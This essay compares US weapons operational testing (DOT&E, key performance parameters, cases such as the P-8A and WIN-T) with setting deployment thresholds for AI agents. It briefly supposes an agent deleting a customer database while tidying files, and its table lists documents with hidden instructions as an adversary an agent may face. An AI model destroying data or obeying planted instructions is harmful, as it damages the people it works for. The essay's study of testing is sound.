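# What US weapons testing teaches about pass/fail thresholds for deploying AI agents

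## How weapons are tested before fielding, and what a deployment gate is

In operational testing, the kind of troops who will use a new weapon try it in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. In the United States, this happens after the developer has checked the weapon against its specification and a factory has built a small first batch. The results go to the Secretary of Defense and Congress before the Pentagon decides whether to buy the weapon in quantity.

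People who build and buy AI agents now face a similar decision about when an agent has shown enough to start work. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, with limited human direction. It might settle insurance claims or change the software that runs a company's website. The Pentagon has been making such decisions about weapons for decades, with written requirements and an outside office reporting on the results, and it has made many mistakes.

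### Why Congress created the test office

In 1971, according to the National Academies, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress. The Deputy Secretary of Defense then told each military service to assign its operational tests to a field command independent of both the developers and the eventual users. The services still do this, through commands called operational test agencies.

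Congress went further in 1983 by creating the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or simply the test office). In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the watchdog group POGO traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code sets the rules that protect the office's independence. The President appoints the Director, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. The Director can give views directly to the Secretary without anyone else's approval, and does not report to the officials who buy weapons. The Director can advise on developmental testing, which developers use to find faults, but can have no other responsibility for it, so the office does not evaluate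 its own work.

For a major weapons program, another section of the U.S. Code bars operational testing until the Director has approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. The Director also decides how many copies of the weapon the testers get. After testing, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same text as the Secretary. The Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batch, until the defense committees have that report.

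The section does not require the report to be favorable. The Pentagon may buy a weapon that the report finds unsuitable, as long as the initial test is complete and Congress has the report. It may also field a weapon early, in which case the Director reports as soon as practicable afterwards. The law therefore guarantees a realistic test and a report to Congress on the result. Those duties still stand, although POGO reports that the Director's office has lost more than half its staff.

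### From written requirement to full production

An imaginary Army scout helicopter would begin as a document in which the Army, as sponsor, sets out what the aircraft must do. The format comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018), the rulebook for a joint requirements process. The Pentagon has since ordered that process closed, in *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, but its terms appear throughout the test record.

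The manual sorts requirements into three tiers. Key performance parameters (KPPs) are the top tier, and missing one can put the whole program in question. Key system attributes are the second. AcqNotes' *Key System Attributes*, a page on a reference site for defense buyers, describes them as crucial to achieving a KPP or necessary in the sponsor's judgment. Additional performance attributes are the lowest tier. The 2018 edition kept energy, system survivability, force protection and sustainment as compulsory KPPs. It removed training and the ability to exchange data with other systems from the compulsory list, though sponsors still had to address data exchange in some tier. None of the four compulsory KPPs covers whether a scout helicopter finds the enemy, so the sponsor has to write that requirement itself.

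KPPs and key system attributes each have two values. The threshold is the minimum acceptable value, and the objective is the higher value the sponsor hopes for. Between the two, a program can trade performance against cost and schedule, as AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter* explains. The gap can be small, as in one example from DOT&E's guidance, *Requirements Rationale*, which sets the mission reliability threshold at 89% and the objective at 90%.

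Testers often express reliability in hours instead, as the mean time between operational mission failures: the average operating time between faults serious enough to stop the mission. The two are easy to connect if faults arrive at a constant rate. With a mission of $t$ hours and a mean time between failures of $M$ hours, the chance of finishing without such a fault is

$$R = e^{-t/M}.$$

If the helicopter flies two-hour missions, a threshold of 89% works out to about 17 hours between failures, and an objective of 90% to about 19 hours.

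Once the requirement is settled, a contractor designs the aircraft and developmental testing begins. Contractors and government engineers both run these tests to find faults. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes the tests as a source of feedback on the design before production or deployment. An engine failure on the test stand is useful in this phase because a redesign is still fairly cheap.

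Operational testers can start work before developmental testing ends. The Department of Defense's current instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), tells them to use data from developmental tests where they can, under a formal scoring process that determines which data count. They may also run an operational assessment on a pre-production aircraft to warn the program manager of likely problems. For a major program, this assessment cannot replace the full operational test later.

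Then an official known as the milestone decision authority lets the factory start low-rate production. The initial operational test traditionally uses aircraft from this batch because the Army is buying production aircraft, and a hand-tuned prototype shows only what the design can do. The instruction therefore calls for test articles built with the parts, tools and processes planned for full production. The aircraft must run the software version meant for the field, and the mechanics get drafts of the manuals they would use there.

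Once the service has certified that the helicopter is ready, the Army's operational test agency takes over for the initial operational test and evaluation. Trained Army crews fly missions against an opposing force, with jamming and cyberattack where a real enemy would use them. The test has to run end to end, so it includes the other systems the helicopter depends on. If a scout crew finds a target but its message never reaches the artillery, the results should include that failure.

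By law, the contractor's employees may take part in the test only in the roles the Pentagon plans for them when the system is used in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. An assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count as the required test. Testers also conduct live-fire tests, shooting at components first and then, unless the Secretary grants a waiver, at a complete, combat-loaded aircraft.

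The test agency reports its conclusions to the head of its service, and the test office sends its own report to the Secretary and Congress. The milestone decision authority then decides whether to approve full-rate production. Testing can resume after that if the Army modifies the helicopter, gives it a new mission or faces a new threat, or if someone needs to check that a fix has worked.

GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Program offices often cite problems found in testing as a cause of delay. GAO puts more of the blame on the plans, which tend to assume that the weapon will do well in its tests and become unworkable when it does not. GAO also wants testers and users involved from the start, because a test near the end helps troops understand a weapon's limits but does little to speed up development. That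 is a good reason to add earlier tests but not to drop the late one, because the version troops will get does not exist until then.

### Effective, suitable, survivable

The test office gives verdicts rather than a score totaled from key performance parameters (KPPs). The Department of Defense defines each verdict broadly.

A weapon is operationally *effective* to the degree that a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions against an enemy. Because the definition applies to the whole unit, an excellent sensor that gives its crew too many false alarms may still leave the unit ineffective. A weapon is *suitable* if its users can keep it working in the field. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, documentation and the design of the controls. A weapon is *survivable* if it and its crew can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Weapons that attack targets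 also receive a verdict on lethality.

AcqNotes states that performance below a threshold is not operationally effective or suitable. The Department's definitions don't include that rule, or a rule that a system above every threshold is effective. A helicopter could therefore meet its 89% threshold and still fail as a scout.

A test covers a limited number of missions, so its result also depends partly on chance. Statisticians use the term *consumer's risk* for the probability that a test passes a system that isn't good enough, because the buyer bears that risk. The *producer's risk* is the probability that the test fails a system that is good enough.

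### Agents, configurations and gates

A deployment gate is a decision point at which a system must meet stated conditions before anyone uses it or expands its use. The classic military example is the full-rate production decision. Programs that buy software have no production run to approve, so under the Pentagon's instruction the initial operational test informs the decision to field the software instead.

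AI agents resemble that second case. An extra copy costs almost nothing to make, so an organization can do very little to control risk by controlling production. It can instead control who may use the agent and what the agent may access.

This makes it important to say exactly what was tested. An agent's *configuration* is the combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and human checks used in the test. Two insurers might use the same model in different configurations. At one, the agent drafts a decision on each claim and a clerk approves it. At the other, the agent pays claims of up to $5,000 without human review. Good results at the first insurer are weak evidence about the second, where no clerk catches the errors. Weapons testers face a similar problem, and their scoring process includes rechecking data they had already accepted, in case a later change to hardware or software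 has undermined it.

People who write about AI use "threshold" for two different things. A *performance threshold* is how reliably an agent must do its job, such as settling 98 of every 100 claims correctly. A *dangerous-capability threshold* is the point at which a system can do serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, and its developer must therefore have safeguards in place before release.

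Reaching a performance threshold counts in favor of deployment, while reaching a dangerous-capability threshold brings new obligations. If testers give an agent clumsy instructions and poor tools, it will probably score below its real ability. In a performance test, that low score would probably delay a useful product, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, it could lead to the deployment of a hazardous system without safeguards. Title 10 calls for testing how a weapon performs in the hands of "typical military users", which is a sensible standard for performance, but testers looking for dangerous capabilities want to know what a skilled and determined user could get out of the system.

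A harmful mistake does not by itself reveal a dangerous capability. An agent that deletes a customer database while tidying up files has shown only that it is seriously unreliable, and a performance test should count that heavily.

The defense record is almost entirely about performance. Weapons are supposed to be dangerous, and the test office reports lethality as one of their merits. The closest equivalent to a dangerous-capability threshold in the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual is perhaps its weapon safety review. A panel of experts reads the requirement for a new munition, looks for hazards to the people who will store, handle and fire it, and recommends that the safety endorsement be granted, granted with limitations or withheld. The panel already knows the munition is dangerous and considers whether the precautions are good enough.

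The record of US weapons testing is most useful to an insurer whose AI agent did well in its developer's tests. With real money at stake, the insurer must decide what a test has to show before the agent is allowed to act unsupervised.

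## Systems that passed developmental tests and failed operational ones

The insurer has a good report from its agent's developer and wants to know how far to trust it. Weapons buyers have often been in that position. Many of the cases in which operational tests did not confirm the developer's results come from DOT&E's *The Value of Operational Testing and Evaluation* (2014), a slide briefing. As the title suggests, the test office compiled it to defend its own work. Its cases are useful for learning how a developer's tests can go wrong, but they are very poor evidence of how often that happens. The office's annual reports are better evidence of frequency, because some of them count nearly every program under its oversight that had an operational test that year.

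### Four cases

The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle was a tracked armored carrier designed to bring Marines ashore at high speed from ships beyond the horizon and then operate inland. Its reported developmental results showed no significant problems ahead of a 2007 production review. The test office had doubts because the vehicle had done badly in a 2002 operational test, so it pressed for another in 2006, with realistic combat loads and operations in the water. In that test, the unit with the new vehicles attempted 14 missions and completed two.

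Breakdowns and the burden of maintenance were the main reasons. Testers put the mean time between operational mission failures at 4.5 hours, compared with an estimate of 15 hours from developmental testing and a KPP threshold of 43.5 hours. If faults arrive at a constant rate, a vehicle that just met the threshold would complete an eight-hour mission without a mission-ending fault about 83% of the time, compared with 59% at the developmental estimate and 17% at the rate seen in the operational test. The vehicle also had to lose 1,800 pounds of armor, which DOT&E counted against both its water performance and its protection, two more KPPs.

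It took a realistic test to show that the developmental estimate of 15 hours was too high by a factor of more than three. But even that estimate was only about a third of the 43.5-hour threshold, so the shortfall was clear before the operational test. Programs expect reliability to grow as engineers fix faults, which may be why such a large shortfall did not count as a significant problem.

The Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) is mostly software, so it resembles an AI agent more closely. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2* explains that military and intelligence users order, generate and distribute encryption keys with it, through central sites that the National Security Agency operates and client computers around the world. One version went through two rounds of developmental testing and met the objectives of both. An independent team from the Joint Interoperability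 Test Command, a Pentagon test organization, ran one of those rounds, and the results led to the decision to proceed to an operational assessment.

The same command then ran the operational assessments, this time with scenarios based on users' missions. Its testers found more than 200 defects on the first day, many in mission-critical functions, and nearly 1,000 in all. DOT&E concluded that if the Pentagon had fielded the system right after the last developmental round, users could not have delivered critical keys to the field. The program corrected and retested every mission-critical defect before the initial operational test.

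The developmental rounds checked functions, while the assessments had people try to get a job done. That difference explains the result better than the testers' independence does, because an independent team from the same command had just passed the system. Software can pass a check of every function and still fail when a user needs five of them in a row, each working on the output of the one before. An insurer that paid an outside firm to repeat the developer's feature checks would get independence but little realism. DOT&E also thought that a robust developmental test should have caught most, if not all, of the defects, so the case is as much evidence of weak early testing as of the value of late testing.

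WIN-T Increment 2 was an Army network designed to keep commanders connected on the move by satellite and ground radio. Developmental testers worked with small numbers of its components, but in the May 2012 operational test a full brigade used it. Both the satellite and ground networks were unstable, the ground radios had very limited range, and reliability was very low. The interface was so complicated that soldiers had to stop their vehicle to clear a fault, which could take them out of the fight for half an hour or more.

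Developmental testing had found none of these problems, and DOT&E blames the jump in scale. That is convincing for the unstable network, because each added vehicle brings more links and more traffic. It does not explain the interface, which would be just as confusing in a single vehicle. More likely, the people using the screens in the earlier tests knew the system too well to find it confusing. The brigade test changed both the number of vehicles and the kind of user, so it could not fully separate their effects.

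A second operational test in May 2013 found similar problems, and the Army's target for a full-rate production decision slipped from September 2012 to May 2015. DOT&E's *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists a third test, which again found significant problems in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Another Army network radio, the Mid-Tier Networking Vehicular Radio (MNVR), had significant problems in two of those three areas in a user test the same year. However, WIN-T's first test showed that commanders could reach their subordinates in most cases, and DOT&E credits the program's fixes with a significant improvement.

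The Airborne Laser Mine Detection System is designed to detect, from a helicopter, mines floating on the surface or moored just below it. The Navy did all of its developmental testing in the Gulf of Mexico near Panama City, Florida, and only within the narrow range of water clarity and other conditions specified in the written requirement. Operational testers asked for more varied conditions. The system performed poorly when the Navy tried it in murkier water, like that of the Persian Gulf.

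The Navy's predictions of water clarity before the test were also inaccurate. The system's own clarity readings then disagreed with the values that crews worked out from their tactics guide, which reflected experience from the Florida tests. These problems seem to me more worrying than the detector's failure in murky water, because crews could still use the detector if they could tell when the water was too murky.

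 For an agent, the equivalent would be a confidence score that the developer had calibrated only on its own tidy test cases.

### Why the earlier tests missed the faults

In developmental testing, the mine detector faced conditions that were too mild, and KMI's testers tried only scripted functions. WIN-T's tests needed more vehicles and more ordinary users. Other causes in the shorter cases were tests that were too short, weak adversaries and poor integration with other systems.

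The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) imitates an aircraft on enemy radar. It has to work after a bomber has carried it for up to 60 hours, but the program office decided against long carriage flights during development. The test office asked for them in the operational test. Two decoys that had spent a week on the wing of a B-52 in Guam and more than 40 hours in flight lost power early. Investigators found that water in the fuel bladder, probably from a rainstorm, had frozen at altitude and blocked the fuel filter. The Air Force fitted a new filter.

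The constant-rate formula would count 20 flights of two hours each as the same 40 hours of testing, but those flights would probably never have produced this fault. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next is hard to test for the same reason. Testers would learn little about how it behaves on its hundredth day from a thousand runs that each start without notes.

Developmental tests of an upgrade to the Mk 54 torpedo used undemanding scenarios without an adversary. When the Navy added a more realistic target and enemy tactics, it found that the MH-60R helicopter could not set up the torpedo properly and so could not have fired it in combat. The Army at first left network attacks out of the 2012 operational test of the AH-64E Apache helicopter, saying the aircraft was invulnerable to them. A team playing the attacker got limited access in the last week and found several ways to corrupt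 or exploit the aircraft's data.

Integration faults are harder to plan for. The Aegis Weapon System runs the defenses of Navy cruisers and destroyers. In a 2011 test, a cruiser faced a cruise missile, slow aircraft and small boats at once. Some of its radar and gun equipment had broken down beforehand, so the ship had to maneuver at high speed to keep the working equipment pointed at the attackers. A software fault then made its defensive missile destroy itself. The Navy traced the failure to a coding error and fixed it, but the error had exposed two more software problems. Nobody could recreate the conditions at sea, so the Navy planned to verify those fixes in simulation. DOT&E later listed significant problems in three tests of Aegis software version 9.

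Chance also played a part with the Patriot air defense system. Army doctrine was to fire two interceptors at each incoming missile, but the Army wanted to fire only one in its flight tests. The test office persuaded it to fire two. One developmental flight test with two interceptors revealed no problem. In the 2002 operational test, the second interceptor failed to launch because of leftover test code that mattered only when both interceptors were in the same position in their canisters. Firing two made it possible to find the fault, but finding it still depended on how they were loaded.

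The most useful example of an integration failure for software buyers is the Pentagon's Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), which compares fingerprints and other biometric data from the field with stored records and watchlists. Between 2010 and 2014, the program tried four times to deploy version 1.2 and had to go back to version 1.0 each time. According to DOT&E, the program kept fixing faults in an artificial environment, but the system then failed in the real one.

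In August 2014, Army testers fed live data to both versions but let only the old one send answers to the field. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* (2015) says that intelligence analysts saw thousands of discrepancies between the two versions' matches, including more than 1,800 on one of four custom watchlists. The new version's answers also failed to meet the specifications of the FBI's fingerprint system. The Army postponed the second phase of the test until October to deal with five problems.

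An insurer could copy this arrangement cheaply by giving its agent every live claim without letting the agent's decisions take effect. When two answers differed, someone would still have to work out which was right. The name of the exercise also matters little. DOT&E says the Army could have run the same trial as a developmental test, provided it was just as realistic.

The table sorts the cases by what the earlier tests lacked. Most have more than one cause, so the sorting is rough.

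| Missing from the earlier tests | Military case | Possible counterpart for a claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale | WIN-T Increment 2 | Thousands of claims after a storm, all using the same tools |
| Ordinary users | WIN-T's interface | Clerks who give vague or incomplete instructions |
| Whole tasks instead of scripted steps | KMI | A claim from first notice to payment, including an appeal |
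| Harsh conditions | Mine detector, Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle | Poor scans and missing records |
| Long duration | MALD | Errors that build up in saved notes |
| Capable adversaries | Mk 54, AH-64E | Forged invoices, or documents with hidden instructions |
| Links to other live systems | ABIS, Aegis | The actual payment and customer databases |

The briefing's cases are more dramatic than typical problems. In its FY2015 count, DOT&E attributes seven of 20 new suitability problems to low reliability, seven to training and documentation, and two to usability. All five new survivability problems were cybersecurity vulnerabilities. New effectiveness problems came mainly from unexpectedly low performance in realistic conditions or against a demanding threat, which roughly fits the table.

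A manual can also be correct without making a risk clear. The documentation for a missile-defense system on the CH-53E helicopter gave the time for each step of a restart, but only a realistic test showed that the steps together could leave a crew at risk for an extended period during a combat mission.

### How often operational tests find something new

In 2011, the test office began including a section on "problem discovery" in its annual reports because Congress was concerned that operational tests were finding problems that developmental tests should have caught. The counts for two years help show how common cases like those in the briefing were. A problem is "significant" here if it was bad enough to hurt the office's assessment of the system.

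| Result | FY2014, by program | FY2015, by test |
|---|---|---|
| No significant problem | 15 | 27 |
| Only problems already known | 15 | 19 |
| At least one new problem | 18 | 29 |
| Total | 48 | 75 |

In the two years, 38% and 39% of the entries involved a significant problem that nobody had known about. The units differ, because some programs had several tests in FY2015 and KMI alone had three, but the rates are very close.

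Operational testing seems to discover less when problems are counted individually. In FY2014 the tests showed 27 new significant problems and 42 old ones. DOT&E judged that 11 of the 27 could not have been found earlier, so only about one in six significant problems (11 of 69) required an operational test to find. Better developmental testing could have found the other 16 new ones. DOT&E makes the same complaint about a 2013 missile-defense flight test, which revealed some network configuration errors that thorough ground testing could have caught.

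The effort spent on the 42 old problems was still worthwhile, because people can know about a fault without knowing how much it matters. Contractor tests had already revealed faults in the Ship Self Defense System, which coordinates a ship's defenses against missiles. Fixing them was a low priority until an operational test showed that the ship might fail to engage incoming cruise missiles. On a Navy jet, engineers had seen cabin pressure problems in earlier testing and taken them for isolated events, but the problems turned up again on three aircraft.

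Other programs knew about problems before operational testing and went ahead anyway. The P-8A patrol aircraft, for instance, entered a test with a known weakness in submarine search because the Navy planned to fix it in a later upgrade. In FY2014, nine programs encountered known effectiveness problems again in their initial or follow-on tests, and five of them had not identified fixes beforehand. A better test would not have helped those five much, because they already knew about the problems.

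The counts have biases. The test office decides which problems are significant and which ones developers could have found sooner, and it has an interest in both answers. Some classified programs are missing from the FY2015 figures. Weak systems can also drop out before they are counted, which biases the counts in the other direction. Four of the 15 clean programs in FY2014 were clean only after a delay to fix problems.

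The office has also argued against testing systems that plainly were not ready. According to DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the Director advised the Pentagon in 2014 to drop a planned evaluation of an early version of the F-35 fighter because it would only confirm that the aircraft had limited military use. The Pentagon agreed, but the Army rejected similar advice about its new air and missile defense system and held the test. The testers could evaluate fewer than a third of the effectiveness measures, and the results confirmed the poor performance the office had predicted.

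A larger gap is that none of these counts covers how systems performed in service. They show how often an operational test contradicted or added to earlier results, but not how often a system passed the operational test and then performed poorly in service. Without that second figure, nobody can say how well the operational test itself predicts performance.

The 38% figure gives the insurer reason to be wary, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that its own agent has a hidden serious fault. The figure comes from large military programs, most of which had years of development, while a claims agent may have had a few weeks. The causes apply to the insurer's agent better than the rate does, because each describes a difference between the test and the job that the insurer can look for directly.

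More recent figures deal with verdicts instead of discoveries. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) compares that year with the nine before it.

| Verdict | FY2016–24 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Over the nine years, only about half of the systems that received a verdict were fully effective, and slightly fewer were suitable. The FY2025 numbers are too small to show a trend in effectiveness. If the underlying rate were still 53%, four or fewer successes out of 11 would occur about one year in five. The fall in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, though 13 systems is still a small group. Problems with hardware and software reliability, safety and training caused the shortfalls. Of the seven systems that were not fully effective in FY2025,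 DOT&E rated four partially effective.

In 10 of 28 reports that year, the office lacked the data to fully assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability. It rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for these shortcomings was that the system tested did not represent the one troops would receive. An insurer whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months would almost always have that problem.

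## What the requirement measures

More realistic tests cannot fix a program whose requirements cover the wrong thing. An insurer could run its claims agent on live data for a month, confirm that it meets every figure in the contract, and still have an agent that settles claims badly. Some weapons programs followed the rules and still ended up with requirements that covered the wrong thing. The sponsor chooses which characteristics become key performance parameters (KPPs), and reviews during development mostly check progress against them.

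### The P-8A Poseidon

Boeing adapted its 737 airliner into the P-8A Poseidon, the replacement for the Navy's P-3C Orion patrol aircraft. Its main job is hunting submarines, which the crew finds by dropping sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound, and attacks with torpedoes. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Naval Air Systems Command Needs to Improve Management of Waiver Requests* (2015), the Navy's requirements document gave finding, tracking and destroying submarines as the primary reason for buying the aircraft. Yet the Navy made none of those tasks a KPP and ranked them as secondary requirements or lower.

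The P-8A's key performance parameters (KPPs) covered what the aircraft needed before it could start work. The published figures come from the Department of Defense's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft (P-8A)* (2014), a regular progress report on the program.

| KPP | Threshold | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mission radius | 1,200 nautical miles | 1,262 nautical miles |
| Load of sonobuoys and weapons | 10,000 lb | 13,275 lb |
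| Initial altitude on station | 25,000 ft | 39,000 ft |
| Share of time available for missions | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Force protection | 100% | 100% |
| Data exchange | Supports critical joint operations | Supports joint operations fully |

An aircraft could reach every one of these thresholds without ever finding a submarine.

Navy crews flew 93 missions in the operational test from September 2012 to March 2013, some during fleet exercises in Guam, Britain and Japan. In May 2013, the Department of Defense's *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013) reported that the program was on track to meet all its KPPs. DOT&E, the test office, gave a mixed assessment in *P-8A Poseidon*. The aircraft flew well and broke down less often than the P-3C. Crews that already knew roughly where a submarine was could search a small area and attack about as well as P-3C crews.

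The P-8A could not search a broad area by sound, which the P-3C could do with a system that the P-8A lacked. It also had trouble with submarines that tried to evade it. The test office concluded that the P-8A provided only a small fraction of the search capability that most Navy operational plans needed. The office also found the aircraft not effective for gathering intelligence because of problems with its radar, sensor integration and data transfer.

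J. Michael Gilmore, then the test office's Director, raised this with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in September 2013. DOT&E had found that the P-8A could comply with every KPP and key system attribute and still have significant shortfalls in its missions. Gilmore (2014) wrote in *FY 2013 Annual Report* that an aircraft could even satisfy every KPP without being able to carry out any mission, as long as it was reliable, had radios and self-protection equipment, and could carry its load far enough.

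The real aircraft fell slightly short of full compliance. It was available 67% of the time against a threshold of 80%, which the program expected to reach two years after the first squadrons were ready. The test office judged it against an interim Navy requirement of 60%. A year later, DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon MMA* also rated the aircraft only partially compliant with the data exchange KPP. Neither shortfall had much to do with finding submarines, so Gilmore's argument holds.

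The choice of KPPs also determined who had to be told about problems. If a program is going to miss a KPP threshold, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which approves requirements for the Joint Chiefs, reviews whether the weapon is still worth having. The P-8A program asked to begin its operational test with 28 unresolved reports of flight deficiencies, including critical ones that affected all three of its main missions. None of the deficiencies put a KPP at risk, so the Navy could agree without the Council assessing the consequences. By the full-rate production decision in January 2014, the program had accepted 13 aircraft, for $2.6 billion, that the DoD Inspector General said could not fully perform their primary missions.

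A system can also miss KPP thresholds and still be fit for use. The Virginia-class submarine missed two in its operational test, but DOT&E rated it effective and suitable because it matched or beat the older Los Angeles class in every mission area.

### How the Pentagon answered

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, defended the P-8A before a House committee soon after the production decision, according to the Military.com article *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes*. Kendall accepted that the test office's report was factually correct. "It can't do certain things," he said of the deficiencies. "It doesn't mean that it's a bad design." But he objected that the report ignored the Navy's plan, which had always been to field an aircraft that could hunt submarines in a local area and to add wider searches in later increments.

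That is a reasonable way to build an aircraft, and the Navy had a funded upgrade planned, but this doesn't explain the choice of KPPs. The Navy could have written a modest KPP for local search in the first increment and a harder one for the next. Without either, officials could call the program compliant even if the first increment didn't do what Kendall described.

Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, flew on an eight-hour patrol and said that the aircraft was exceeding its KPPs "by a wide margin". He was right about altitude and load, but this did not answer Gilmore's complaint that an aircraft could exceed its KPPs and still be no good at hunting submarines.

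The Navy made its best argument in its reply to the Inspector General. The fleet urgently needed a new airframe because its P-3Cs were aging, while the sensors and weapons derived from mature technology that already did the same missions on the P-3C. The Navy argued that it was therefore logical to make the performance of the aircraft itself one of the most critical requirements. Officials also discussed cost and performance with each other daily and did not depend on the requirements document to learn what the fleet needed.

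This argument is partly right. A short list of KPPs should concentrate on what is uncertain, and an unproven airframe is more uncertain than a proven sensor. But the argument depends on the old capability carrying over to the new aircraft, and in the test some of it had not. The broad-area search system was missing, and several of the failures came from integrating sensors and communications. A KPP requiring the new aircraft to search at least as well as the old one would have tested the Navy's assumption directly.

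The Joint Chiefs mostly agreed with Gilmore. The Vice Chairman wrote in October 2013 that he shared the concerns, and promised "amplifying and clarifying" language in the requirements manual. Ten months later, the Joint Staff gave the Inspector General a list of 27 major changes planned for the manual, and none dealt with the problem. The Joint Staff did not plan language to address it until the audit was under way. That language would require sponsors to make the characteristics most critical to the mission into KPPs, and the Council to check that they had. The Navy rejected a related recommendation that sponsors certify to the Joint Chiefs that a waiver did not harm the primary requirements. It considered the existing oversight adequate and thought that involving the Council in waivers would be a significant administrative burden.

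### Four more ways to measure the wrong thing

The P-8A's requirements described supporting characteristics and left out the mission. Other programs did include something closer to the mission and measured it badly.

**Part of the chain.** The Navy's Vertical Launch Anti-Submarine Rocket (VLA) carries a homing torpedo from a ship to the neighborhood of a submarine. Its requirement measured a part of the attack instead of the whole chain. For the attack to work, the ship has to locate the submarine, the rocket has to deliver the torpedo and the torpedo has to find and hit its target. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked, then

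$$P(\text{success}) = p_{\text{locate}} \times p_{\text{deliver}} \times p_{\text{hit}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 0.7, 0.95 and 0.5. The rocket looks excellent, but only a third of attacks succeed, and a perfect rocket would raise that to just 35%. The P-8A had a similar problem. DOT&E found that limitations of its Mk 54 torpedo made the aircraft less effective against evasive submarines, however well it delivered the weapon.

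**Missing mission equipment.** The reconnaissance version of the Army's Stryker armored vehicle had a requirement that left out the mission equipment. That equipment is the reason for sending a reconnaissance vehicle anywhere, so a Stryker could pass on the strength of its engine and wheels. The effect on a reliability figure can be large. If the vehicle and its equipment fail independently at constant rates, the combined mean time between failures $M$ follows from

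$$\frac{1}{M} = \frac{1}{M_{\text{vehicle}}} + \frac{1}{M_{\text{equipment}}}.$$

If a vehicle runs 100 hours between failures and the equipment it carries runs 25, the crew has only 20 hours between failures of one or the other.

Contractors have a fair reason to want such exclusions, since a company that builds the vehicle does not want to pay for faults in sensors that the government supplied. A contract can deal with that by recording who is responsible for each fault, but the crew still needs to know how often the whole system stops working. In the P-8A's test, crews abandoned only 1.6% of missions in the air, but more than three-quarters of the critical failures in the mission systems came from software. Anyone judging the P-8A only as a means of transport would have missed most of those failures.

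**An average over easy and hard cases.** Submarines use the BLQ-10 receiver to pick up signals such as an enemy's radar. Its requirement set an average, and an average can hide the hard cases. For a receiver that identifies a fraction $p_i$ of each kind of signal, where that kind makes up a share $w_i$ of the total, the average is

$$\bar{p} = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

A receiver that identifies 95% of common signals and 20% of difficult ones would average 87.5% on a test where a tenth of the signals are difficult, but 72.5% on one where three-tenths are. The result therefore depends on whoever picks the mix of signals, and the difficult ones may well be those that a submarine's captain most needs to know about.

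Sponsors can also leave the hard cases out of the KPPs altogether. The E-2D Advanced Hawkeye is a radar aircraft that warns a carrier group of approaching aircraft and ships. The Navy made detecting aircraft a KPP only for when the radar was not being jammed. The DoD Inspector General pointed out that the Navy put detecting aircraft under jamming, and detecting anything on the surface of the sea, in the third tier of requirements. Yet the Navy's own document called detecting air and sea contacts a core function.

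**A useless system can meet its specification.** The Army planned to give infantry brigades a set of sensors that would warn them of enemy activity. For some of these sensors, the KPPs required only that the images show recognizable human faces at given distances, and set no detection range or probability of detection. At the test office's urging, the Army tried the sensors against a capable opposing force, whose soldiers could easily spot the large antennas that sent the pictures back. DOT&E reports that many of the sensors met their KPPs but were useless to soldiers. The Army canceled the parts of the program it did not need.

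Image quality matters in a camera and is easy to measure on a test range, which is perhaps why it became the requirement. But nobody had asked whether a soldier could put the device in a field and learn something from it before the enemy found it, so a better specification for image quality would not have helped.

### Testing to the requirement or to the mission

The test office deals with these problems by testing for mission success, whatever the requirement covers. Gilmore told testers that their measures must reflect whether a unit accomplished its mission and address the reason for buying the system. Checking thresholds was a small part of the job. The larger aim was to learn how performance changes across all the conditions in which troops will use the weapon.

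Program officials object that if testers can measure whatever they consider important, they can create a new requirement that nobody approved or funded. A requirement comes out of bargaining over what a service needs and can pay for. The contractor then designs to it, and the program budgets for it. The Defense Business Board (2016), a panel that advises the Pentagon on management, listed "philosophical differences" over testing to original or new requirements among its findings.

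Congress also heard the complaint. According to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again*, the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted GAO to study how much weapons testing was "in excess of levels necessary to demonstrate compliance with program requirements". POGO believed an industry campaign was behind the wording.

The resulting study, GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), gives the officials limited support. The test office oversaw 454 programs from fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and the military services named 42 that had a significant dispute with it. GAO looked closely at ten of the most serious. Service officials told GAO that some of the testing went beyond what they thought necessary and took too little account of limited resources, but GAO judged that the test office had valid and substantive concerns in all ten cases. Most of the disputes added little cost or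 delay.

In 2011, the acquisition chief had commissioned an independent assessment of the same complaint. It found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements or costs to programs. The finding is somewhat more credible because the acquisition side had both made the complaints and commissioned the assessment.

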